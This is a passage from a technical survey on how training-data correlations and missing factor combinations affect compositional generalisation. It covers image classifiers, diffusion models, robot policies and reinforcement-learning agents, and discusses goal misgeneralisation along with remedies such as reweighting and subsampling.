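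The same researchers trained CLIP-style models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs, in which the association between topic and camera settings was 0.17, 0.26 or 0.40. The models trained with the weakest association recognised image content best, and those trained with the strongest did worst. The sets also differed in their topics, so the correlation may not explain the whole difference in performance.

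Stojnić and colleagues also tested a remedy for the weaker associations that occur naturally in ImageNet. Randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting some to greyscale during training made the classifier much less sensitive to both compression and camera type. The method needs no compression or camera labels, but users must know that the unwanted cue lies in fine pixel detail. It would be a poor choice for tasks in which colour or fine detail determines the answer.

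## Experiments that vary which combinations are seen in training

In the JPEG experiment on ImageNet, every class appeared with every compression setting, however rarely. Other researchers list every combination of factor values, train a model on some of them and test it on the rest. The most informative experiments also fix the total number of training images, so a model trained on more combinations is trained on fewer images of each. Any gain then comes from variety rather than extra data. Researchers usually include each individual value somewhere in training, which Wiedemer and colleagues call compositional support. Otherwise the test would require extrapolation to unseen values as well as recombination of seen ones.

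### Coverage and correlation on a 10 × 10 grid

Suppose two factors each take the values 1 to 10, and the training set contains 20 of the 100 combinations in equal amounts. If we pick the 20 combinations at random, the correlation between the factors averages zero and lies within 0.2 of zero in about two draws out of three. If we instead pick five 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal of the grid, coverage is still 20% but the correlation is 0.97.

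The gaps also have different shapes. With random cells, about 56% of the unseen cells share an edge with a training cell. With the blocks, only 30% do, and the corner (1, 10) is eight steps from the nearest training cell.

We can't tell from ρ or coverage whether the training cells determine the rule. An additive rule on this grid has 19 free numbers. There are ten for each factor, minus one because adding a constant to one function and subtracting it from the other changes nothing. A learner therefore needs at least 19 cells. They must include every value of both factors and be linked, so that one can get from any training cell to any other by moving along rows and columns, stopping only on training cells.

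| Training cells | Number | ρ | Do they determine an additive rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 10 | 1 | No |
| Five 2 × 2 blocks along the diagonal | 20 | 0.97 | No |
| Staircase along the diagonal | 19 | 0.98 | Yes |
| Staircase plus one far corner | 20 | 0.73 | Yes |
| First row and first column (an L) | 19 | −0.60 | Yes |
| Random | 20 | about 0 | Rarely |

Random cells usually fail because they miss some values entirely. Each value has about a 10% chance of being absent, so on average about two of the 20 values never appear.

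The staircase succeeds despite its high correlation, but only through long chains of inference. To predict the corner (10, 1), a learner has to add and subtract the labels of all 19 cells, so noise of variance σ² in each label produces a prediction error of variance 19σ². With the L, a learner can predict any missing cell from only three training cells.

### More combinations or more images

Sethi and colleagues trained diffusion models to draw a single coloured shape, to compare the effect of more varied training data with that of more data. They used a random 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 combinations of four shapes and eight colours for training, and counted a sample as correct only if both shape and colour were right. The table gives the results for about 15,000 training images.

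| Combinations in training | Images of each | Correct on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (25%) | about 1,900 | 38% |
| 16 (50%) | about 940 | 90% |
| 24 (75%) | about 630 | 100% |

Accuracy rose with coverage even though the model was trained on fewer images of each combination. Adding images at the same coverage did not consistently improve accuracy across totals of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 images.

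Results with 25% of the combinations (8 of the 32) varied widely between runs, and the design makes failure likely. Eight combinations can include all eight colours only if each colour appears with a single shape. Colour then determines shape in training, and the model has no evidence that a colour can appear with more than one shape. A separate experiment, with somewhat different images and training, used 11 of the 32 combinations and only about 3,400 images. On unseen combinations, its models got the shape right in 93% of samples and the colour right in 94.5%. Eleven is also the minimum number of cells that can determine an additive rule on a 4 × 8 grid, although this may be a coincidence.

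In a wider comparison with up to eight shapes and 16 colours, accuracy was about 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average. It was between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. The choice of which combinations to leave out, made at random, had little effect. Accuracy across five different draws at 50% coverage was 100% four times and 87.5% once, no more variation than the researchers saw when they retrained on a single draw.

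Six partners per value is not a general threshold. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of neural networks to communicate. One network received the values of two attributes and sent a three-symbol message, from which the other had to reconstruct both values. The researchers drew 10,000 distinct inputs from grids of three sizes, trained on 90% of them and tested on the rest.

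| Grid | Share of the grid sampled | Average partners per value in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 100 | 100% | 90 | 92.7% |
| 140 × 140 | 51% | 64 | 66.7% |
| 200 × 200 | 25% | 45 | 22.8% |

On the largest grid, training with 45 partners per value was not nearly enough for the networks to generalise. The larger grids also gave the networks more values to communicate, so lower density may not explain the whole drop.

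The coverage a model needs also depends on which factors are paired. Sethi and colleagues repeated their test with other pairs, and the table shows accuracy on one factor from each pair for unseen combinations.

| Pair (factor scored) | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size (size) | 46% | 96% | 99.7% |
| Position and rotation (rotation) | 6% | 74% | 100% |
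| Position and shape (shape) | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Size and shape (size) | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Shape and number of objects (shape) | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Every combination in these runs had the same number of images, so training on more combinations also meant training on more images. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra images rather than the greater variety. The models never combined shape and number well, mostly because they drew objects that touched and merged into one.

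High coverage inside the training range did not improve accuracy outside it. The models for position and rotation learned four arrow angles, 90° apart. When prompted for any other angle at 75% coverage, they never drew it correctly and nearly always drew the closest learned angle. When size and position were both out of range, accuracy fell to 2.8% for size and 1.1% for position. In models of a single factor, increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not improve extrapolation either.

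### Gaps that form a solid region

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image classifiers to name two properties of each image, such as a digit and its colour. In training, each value of one property appeared with k neighbouring values of the other, wrapping round at the end of the grid. This arrangement is closer to correlated data than random gaps are. With k = 2 on a 10 × 10 grid, it is the staircase plus one far corner. If the properties were ordered, ρ would be 1 at k = 1, 0.73 at k = 2 and 0.15 at k = 5, although half the grid would still be missing in contiguous blocks at k = 5.

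The researchers quadrupled the number of training images, using three values per property and k = 1, but accuracy still dropped by 60% to 80% on unseen combinations. At k = 1 each property determines the other, so more images could not have separated them. The fixed-budget results on colour and shape are better evidence that variety matters more than quantity, because extra images also didn't help the models there when training included several partners per value.

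Uselis and colleagues report that accuracy on unseen combinations rose sharply with coverage. It was at chance when training covered less than 10% of the grid, 60% to 80% when it covered between 25% and 75%, and over 90% on most datasets when it covered more than 75%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test set to choose the best checkpoint from each training run.

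They also fitted linear probes to the classifiers' internal activity, using examples of every combination. Once training covered about 25% of combinations, these probes identified both properties almost perfectly, but the classifiers still got 20% to 40% of answers wrong on unseen combinations. The probe scores reported by Vafidis and colleagues may similarly be higher than their models' own accuracy on unseen combinations.

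At high coverage, the internal code came close to a sum of one vector per value. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the code is exactly such a sum, and the vectors are independent enough, two combinations per value suffice to learn a classifier that works on all the others. The arrangement of the combinations also matters. The wrap-around design used by Uselis and colleagues links all the values together. Five separate 2 × 2 blocks also give each value two partners, but they leave the offsets between blocks undetermined.

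Large pretrained vision models have only part of this structure. When the researchers estimated the vectors from two combinations per value, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property in every dataset, but no model was accurate on all of them. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, trained on images without captions, did best on shape.

A network can fail to generalise to a contiguous block of unseen combinations even when it receives the factors separately. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, trained networks to draw a blurred spot at given coordinates. The horizontal and vertical coordinates entered through separate units, so the inputs were fully disentangled. They left out a block of positions in the centre or in one corner, but every horizontal and every vertical coordinate still appeared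 in training.

When given a position inside the block, the networks usually drew several spots. Each spot had roughly the right horizontal or vertical coordinate, as if the network had overlaid training images that matched the given position on one coordinate. The input kept the two coordinates separate, but later layers had mixed them. By contrast, the diffusion models of Sethi and colleagues placed a circle within two pixels of the target 97% of the time when the new position lay midway between training positions. The two studies differ both in the networks they used and in the distance from the test positions to the nearest training example.

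Liang and colleagues found that networks could generalise to the missing corner if they were also trained on single factors. They added images of vertical stripes, which show only a horizontal coordinate, and horizontal stripes, which show only a vertical one. Networks trained on stripes alone drew a cross at the requested position, even inside the missing corner. After training on a small number of ordinary spot images, all from outside that corner, the networks drew only the intersection.

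For an image N pixels wide, the number of examples needed for 90% accuracy grew roughly as N³ when the training set contained only spots, but only as N when it also included stripes. Another remedy was to give each coordinate its own image-sized map inside the network and penalise complicated maps. This also worked when a corner was missing from the training set.

The stripes work because each one shows what a single coordinate contributes to the picture. Many factors cannot be isolated this way. For example, a circle cannot have a size without also having a position, so the size-and-position task has no obvious equivalent of a stripe.

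### Choosing which combinations to collect

Covering every combination is especially laborious in robotics, where someone has to demonstrate each one. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for a small training set that would be enough. A simulated arm had to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 tasks. The researchers trained on 16 of them, chosen so that every pairing of object and container, object and button, and container and button appeared exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3, then assign each of the 16 object and container pairs the button whose number is the remainder when the pair's sum is divided by 4.

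After training on 16 of the 64 tasks, the arm succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. After training on all 64, it succeeded in 78.6% of attempts overall. Both training sets contained the same total number of demonstrations, so the full set had a quarter as many per task. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 tasks gave better results than training on all 64.

The researchers also tried many other training sets that included every individual value. In one comparison, success on unseen tasks was 0.8% after training on four tasks, 24% after eight and 82% after 16. The loss on familiar tasks was almost the same in all three cases, so the failures could not be detected from it. Among training sets of the same size, the model was more likely to succeed on an unseen task if more of that task's three pairs had appeared in training.

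Pairwise coverage reduces the number of combinations needed in training only when there are at least three factors, since with two factors it requires every combination. It also requires the pairs that strong correlation removes. The 78.2% result therefore shows that a model may not need every three-way combination, but not how well a model generalises when pairs are missing.

The most extreme training set had only four tasks, those on the diagonal, where the object, container and button all had the same number. The arm mastered these tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. Wang and colleagues then trained it briefly on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the tasks outside the diagonal rose to 54.7%. The arm had now seen these tasks, but training from scratch with the same training budget did considerably worse. From the diagonal tasks, the arm had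 probably learned to grasp, place and press, but not which part of the instruction controlled each step, because the three parts had always matched.

Some pairs matter more than others. In another task, the arm had to put two objects into different containers but was not told which container to use for the first object. The right choice depended on where the second object would go. With the number of training tasks fixed, success on unseen tasks fell as the training set included fewer pairs of first object and second container. Performance on the training tasks improved, probably because each remaining pair had more demonstrations.

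The evidence from human demonstrations is much weaker. After training on nine of 27 tasks, a simulated arm succeeded in 13% of attempts at unseen tasks and 12% of attempts at familiar ones. The similar scores are mildly encouraging, but this is a poor test of recombination because the arm failed most attempts even at the tasks it was trained on.

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared the diagonal, L and staircase patterns in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They measured effort as the number of times someone has to change a factor, such as the table texture or camera position. In simulations with two factors of ten values each, all three patterns performed almost as well with 20 changes as full coverage did with 100. The patterns also generally did better than random combinations for the same effort. With five factors, only the staircase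 clearly beat random selection.

The diagonal did well here but failed in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, probably because a robot can mostly ignore table texture and camera position, so it does not need to know which of the two has changed. Wang and colleagues instead varied the object, container and button instructions, which each require a different action.

Gao and colleagues then trained a real robot to put a fork into a container, varying five factors with four values each. They collected 160 demonstrations for each pattern and also used data from an existing robot dataset to train some models. The table gives the number of successful attempts.

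| Training pattern | Existing robot data | Unseen pairs, same kitchen | Two new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Yes | not tested | 31 of 40 |
| L | Yes | 59 of 90 | 24 of 40 |
| No variation | Yes | 22 of 90 | 1 of 40 |
| Staircase | No | not tested | 0 of 40 |
| L | No | 28 of 90 | 11 of 40 |

Broad earlier experience and varied new data both helped, but neither was enough alone. With the existing data, the staircase did better than the L. The L would be expected to do better if the rule were additive and the data noisy, because it needs much shorter chains of inference. But the staircase combines each new value with more varied values of the other factors than the L, which uses only their standard values. This difference should matter if the factors interact.

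The L can still be the practical choice. If changing the table texture means moving to another room, it is easier to vary the objects in one room and the tables separately than to change both together.

Interactions also explain which pairs of factors were hardest. With the L and the existing data, the robot succeeded in eight of nine unseen combinations for every pair that included fork type, but in only two of nine for fork position and table height. The forks were similar enough to need nearly the same grasp, whereas position and height both change how the arm must move. Gao and colleagues suggest collecting more combinations of factors like these.

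### From random gaps to correlated data

Missing combinations do the most harm when they leave a value of one factor paired with only one value of the other, as on the diagonal or in the colour-and-shape test at 25% coverage, and the output depends on telling the two factors apart. The next priority is missing combinations of factors that jointly determine the output, such as fork position and table height. For ordered factors, a missing corner is probably worse than the same number of scattered missing cells, because the model has to extrapolate much further.

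Results on random gaps apply most directly to unordered factors such as colour and shape. We can reorder the rows and columns of a grid of their combinations without changing the task, which can turn a staircase into a scatter of cells. For these factors, ρ and distance from the diagonal are meaningless, and only the pattern of shared values matters. Many of the factors that Gao and colleagues varied were unordered, so the success of their staircase does not show that a correlation of 0.98 between size and position would be harmless.

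For ordered factors, experiments that leave out combinations at random probably overstate how well models generalise from correlated data. Sethi and colleagues found 46% accuracy for size when training covered 25% of combinations. The band with ρ = 0.97 covers about as much of the square but leaves both far corners empty, so a model trained on it could do better only by learning a rule that stays correct well outside the band. Real correlated data may also contain a few counterexamples in those corners, which a grid with cells either present or absent does not capture.

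These experiments don't establish how large the difference is. That would require training the same model on equal numbers of random and near-diagonal cells, with ordered factors and a fixed number of images. The near-diagonal cells would need to form a staircase, because separate blocks would also break the links between values and make correlation look more harmful than it is.

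## Near-perfect correlation and the effect of a few counterexamples

A few training examples that contradict a correlation may be enough to stop a model from relying on a spurious factor, such as the blue background in Bombari and Mondelli's boat example, instead of the core factor that determines the answer. At ρ = 1, the training data contains no such counterexamples. At lower correlations, the number needed depends on the task, the model and the training method.

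### The four cells

Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs with either water or land in the background. The two kinds of bird are equally common in training, as are the two backgrounds, but only 1% of the photographs show a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. The table compares a rule that uses only the bird with one that uses only the background.

| Cell | Share of training data | Share of uniform test | Accuracy of bird rule | Accuracy of background rule |
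|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 49.5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Landbird on land | 49.5% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbird on land | 0.5% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Landbird on water | 0.5% | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| **All training data** | | | 100% | 99% |
| **Uniform test** | | | 100% | 50% |

If the rare cells hold a share ε of the training data, then ρ = 1 − 2ε. Here ε is 0.01, so ρ is 0.98. A model that improves from 0% to 40% accuracy in the rare cells gains 20 percentage points on the uniform test but only 0.4 on data like the training set. Many researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any cell, which is zero for the background rule.

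Researchers sometimes create such imbalances on purpose. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) used training sets of faces and chest X-rays with 4,975 images in each common cell and 25 in each rare one. These counts give a correlation strength of 0.99, and a model that used only the spurious factor would reach 99.5% training accuracy.

A model can also rely partly on the spurious factor without making any errors. For example, a classifier might take each factor as +1 or −1 and add the two with weights w (core) and v (spurious). In the rare cells the factors disagree, so the classifier is right whenever w exceeds v. As v grows, accuracy on the uniform test stays at 100% until v reaches w, then falls to 50%. A steady rise in reliance on the spurious factor can therefore produce a sudden drop in accuracy. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family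 OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) similarly proves that attraction to a spurious factor can worsen test performance without causing misclassification.

### What decides at perfect correlation

At ρ = 1 the rare cells are empty, so which of the two rules the model learns depends on its inductive biases. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, although nothing in training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape.

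Models often rely on the rule that is easier to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network whose correct answer is the exclusive-or of two inputs, while a simpler, spurious linear feature correlates with it. The paper proves that the spurious feature inevitably dominates when this correlation is as strong as possible. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a spurious factor predicted the label and found that correlation can also make such a factor easier to learn.

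### Coins in random places

The best-known experiments on rare counterexamples use CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin. Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with coins in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

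More than two goals were consistent with the agent's training. In a later version of the experiment, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the part that chooses actions kept moving the agent right, through the wall, in all 114 cases. Apparently, the first part had learned to associate reward with the wall and the second had learned to move right, and neither had learned to seek the coin.

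A moderate success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained without randomly placed coins still collected 59% of them. A baseline that moved right without looking for the coin did only 3.6 points worse, because the coin often lay on its path.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. They counted a goal failure when the agent reached the end without getting the coin. The failure rate fell as the share of levels with random coins rose. Judging by their plot, a share of 2% cut the rate to roughly a third of its level at 0%. In their standard training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels. Agents trained with more random coins also died or got stuck more often, so their success rate rose by less than their goal failure rate fell.

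Counterexamples can also be common but mild. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level generalised to coins anywhere. Most of its training levels contradicted the rule "go to the end", but only slightly. This setup resembles the band around the diagonal more than the mixture with a few scattered points, and the agent generalised well beyond the band.

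### Different thresholds in different tasks

The 2% result does not apply to every task. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of counterexamples from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. The table gives the approximate share that ordinary training needed to learn the right goal.

| Right goal | Misleading goal | Share needed |
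|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese | Go to the corner where the cheese usually is | 10% |
| Reach the cheese | Go to the dish that usually holds the cheese | 1% |
| Open chests | Collect keys, which are usually scarce | 10% |

Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because ordinary training generated new mazes throughout. The rare mazes had little effect on the average reward. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and a share α of mazes are counterexamples, an agent that pursues the misleading goal falls short of the best possible average by at most α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training which stops within ε of the best average can therefore produce such an agent whenever α ≤ ε. They do not predict how often this failure occurs. More thorough training makes ε smaller, much as a linear model trained longer by gradient descent collapses only when ρ is closer to 1.

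Their remedy is to train on mazes with high regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the method selects more of those mazes. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal with 1% counterexamples. In theory, if an agent's largest regret across all mixes of mazes is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward on every mix is within ε of the best possible.

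The best achievable reward is hard to estimate in practice. In the keys-and-chests task, one of the regret-based methods estimated it so poorly that ordinary training outperformed the method. When the researchers calculated the best reward exactly, their most flexible method worked in all three tasks, even with only 0.001% counterexamples. With no counterexamples, it could work only if it was allowed to create some by editing mazes.

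### Why a model may memorise the exceptions

In supervised learning, a model usually sees the same training examples many times and may memorise the rare ones without changing its general rule. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues demonstrated this on two image tasks in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). In CelebA, the model had to identify blonde hair, which correlated with sex. The Waterbirds task is the same as the four-cell example. They varied model size and weighted the training images so that all four cells counted equally.

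| Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smallest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, large models | 0% | at least 42.4% |

Larger models had lower average test error but did worse on the rarest groups, such as blond men. They fitted every training image in those groups but did not generalise to new ones.

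Sagawa and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples only in simulated data, where the spurious factor was much less noisy than the core factor. With 10% counterexamples, worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the four cells were equal in size, large models outperformed all the small ones. Increasing model size was therefore harmful only when the cells were imbalanced and the spurious factor was clear enough relative to the core factor.

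Their explanation is that training favours rules that require less memorisation. In the bird example with 10,000 photographs, the background rule has 100 exceptions to memorise. If 5% of the birds are so unclear that the bird rule misjudges them, that rule has 500. With 10% counterexamples, the background rule would have 1,000 exceptions, more than the bird rule. By this rough count, the model switches from the bird rule to the background rule when the share of counterexamples falls below the bird rule's error rate. As in the linear model with noisy inputs, a clearer core factor moves the collapse closer to ρ = 1.

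A simplified version of their linear model shows how memorisation weakens the effect of counterexamples. Besides the two factors, coded as ±1, give each training image one private feature of size s that no other image shares. It stands for the incidental details that identify the image. Without regularisation, gradient descent eventually approaches, up to scale, the smallest weights that fit every image by a fixed margin. With n common and m rare images, the weights on the two factors satisfy

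w + v = 2n/(2n + s²) and w − v = 2m/(2m + s²).

A new image has none of the memorised private features. If it comes from a rare cell, the classifier gets it right only when the core factor appears at more than v/w of its usual strength. In a photograph of a distant bird, the core factor might not be that strong. The table uses s² = 1,000.

| Training images | Rare images | ρ | Core strength needed in rare cells |
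|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.998 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.98 | 70% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.98 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 17% |

In this model, the number of counterexamples matters far more than their share of the data. The third and fourth rows have the same correlation, but the larger dataset has ten times as many counterexamples and gives a much more reliable rule. The last two rows have very different correlations but almost the same result.

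### Reweighting and balanced sampling

Weighting the four cells equally is importance weighting for a uniform test. With 1% counterexamples, each rare image counts 99 times as much as a common one. This helps when a model is too small or too strongly regularised to fit every image, because the weights then affect which errors it makes. Sagawa and colleagues got their best reweighting results with small models.

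Reweighting the training images does not help a large linear classifier that eventually fits all of them. The classifier must fit each image whatever its weight, so it ends up with the same rule. Balanced sampling that repeats rare images has the same limitation, because the repeats add no new information.

Discarding common images until they are only as numerous as the rare ones does change the rule. In the simplified model, w + v then equals w − v, so the spurious weight v is zero. Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the CelebA images and trained a large network on them. Its worst-group error was 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network, and average error was about 11% for both. But fewer images remain for learning the core factor. In the simplified model with 100 rare images, w falls from 0.56 to 0.17.

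A few counterexamples can also partly correct a model after training. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes an image classifier that had learned to associate a patch with automobiles. Adding the patch to images of other objects changed its answer 33.5% of the time. Updating the classifier on 50 relevant counterexamples reduced this rate to about 10%, compared with 1.2% for a classifier trained on clean data, and raised accuracy on automobiles from 48.3% to 80.5%. Updating it instead on 50 matched images without the patch reduced the rate by only about 9 percentage points.

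*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared 194 models trained on images and text to see how design choices affected worst-group performance. Larger models and datasets alone did not solve the problem.

Neither reweighting nor balanced sampling can help at exactly ρ = 1, because there are no rare images to weight or sample. A cell can also be empty at lower correlations. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog images in a training set. As the share rose, accuracy fell on dogs without the patch and on ships with it. If the training set contained equal numbers of dogs and ships, and only dogs had the patch, a share of 50% would give a ρ of 0.58, but there would still be no patched ships. Reweighting could increase the influence of unpatched dogs, but it could not supply the missing patched ships.

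### A task in which imbalance helped

Balancing the data is not always best. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether the sum of five integers was odd or even. The spurious factor was whether the largest integer was odd or even. They counted a run as successful if, at any checkpoint, the model correctly answered all 2,048 test examples in which the spurious factor gave the wrong answer.

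| Training examples where the spurious factor is right | ρ | Successful runs, one layer | Successful runs, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 2 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0 of 30 | 23 of 30 |

(The one-layer models had one attention head and the two-layer models had two.)

Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer models first learn the spurious rule, which reduces the loss on common examples to almost zero. The counterexamples would then dominate the training signal and push the model towards the correct rule. At 90%, the counterexamples produced much larger gradients than the common examples. But this also happened in the one-layer models, which failed, so large gradients were not enough.

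These results are compatible with those of Sagawa and colleagues. The odd-or-even rule depends on all five integers and is hard to learn even when the spurious factor is uninformative. In the bird task, the core factor is easier to learn, and the main difficulty is getting the model to use it. The highest correlation tested was also only 0.8, with more than 1,600 counterexamples. With stronger regularisation, 15 of the 21 two-layer runs that succeeded at 90% later went back to relying almost entirely on the spurious factor.

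### Robot datasets with one viewpoint per task

Large robot datasets can have strong correlations because different laboratories collect different parts. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot episodes. Its sub-datasets overlap little in their scenes or instructions, so a model can infer the likely tasks from the camera view. In a simulator, three models trained on the collection were told to put a spoon on a towel but instead picked up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

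The researchers reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on one object seen from viewpoint A and another seen from viewpoint B, then tested it with the viewpoints swapped.

| Fine-tuning data | Success with swapped viewpoints | Reliance on viewpoint (0 to 1, judged by people) |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one viewpoint each | 20% | 0.6 |
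| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 55% | 0.15 |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 75% | 0 |

The third object helped even though it left both missing combinations empty. It linked the training cells, as an additive rule requires. With two viewpoints and three objects, such a rule needs at least four filled cells, which is exactly how many there were. The synthetic images filled the missing cells directly but helped less. Pretraining on a large dataset did not prevent the original failure.

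Xing and colleagues measure the link between viewpoint and task by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when neither reveals anything about the other and 1 when each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they derive

4/(C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each sub-dataset, measured in bits of entropy. With one viewpoint and one task in each, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four of each, in every combination within a sub-dataset, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But half of all combinations are still missing, and the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an example came from. A lower value therefore does not guarantee that a model can separate the two factors.

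In their simulations, wider viewpoint ranges within each sub-dataset improved success on new combinations. Widening the ranges while keeping their centres fixed also narrows the gap between the sub-datasets, which may explain part of the improvement. But when each task had its own viewpoint, increasing the number of viewpoints from two to ten reduced one model's success on new combinations to zero.

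### Predictors that disagree

When the training data contain no counterexamples, a designer can train several predictors and choose between them later. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) presents a method that requires every predictor to fit the labelled data but rewards disagreement on separate, unlabelled data. In the bird example, one predictor might classify by the bird and another by the background. They would agree on every training photograph but give opposite answers for a waterbird on land. Labelling a few of the unlabelled photographs then shows which predictor to keep.

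The unlabelled data must include the missing combinations of bird and background, because if they also have ρ = 1, the bird and background rules agree on every photograph. If all four combinations are equally common, a randomly chosen photograph has a 50% chance of distinguishing the two rules, and five have a 97% chance of including at least one that does. Someone who deliberately chooses a photograph on which the predictors disagree needs to label only that one, provided that one of the predictors follows the right rule perfectly.

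Real predictors can also differ by relying on something irrelevant, such as brightness, and then none of them may rely on the bird. Training more predictors makes it more likely that one does, but choosing between them then takes more labels. *Diversify and Disambiguate* tested the method on versions of Waterbirds and CelebA with no counterexamples in the labelled training data. The method needed far fewer labels from the new data than other methods to do well on the rare groups.

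A designer who knows which factor is spurious can supply that knowledge directly. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) considers training sets that lack some groups entirely, and corrects the model using pairs of inputs that should receive the same prediction. For the bird task, a pair could show the same bird on water and on land. The pairs need no bird labels, but someone must know that the background is irrelevant and be able to change it without changing the bird. In CoinRun, a person could provide the missing information by saying whether the reward is for reaching the coin or the end of the level.
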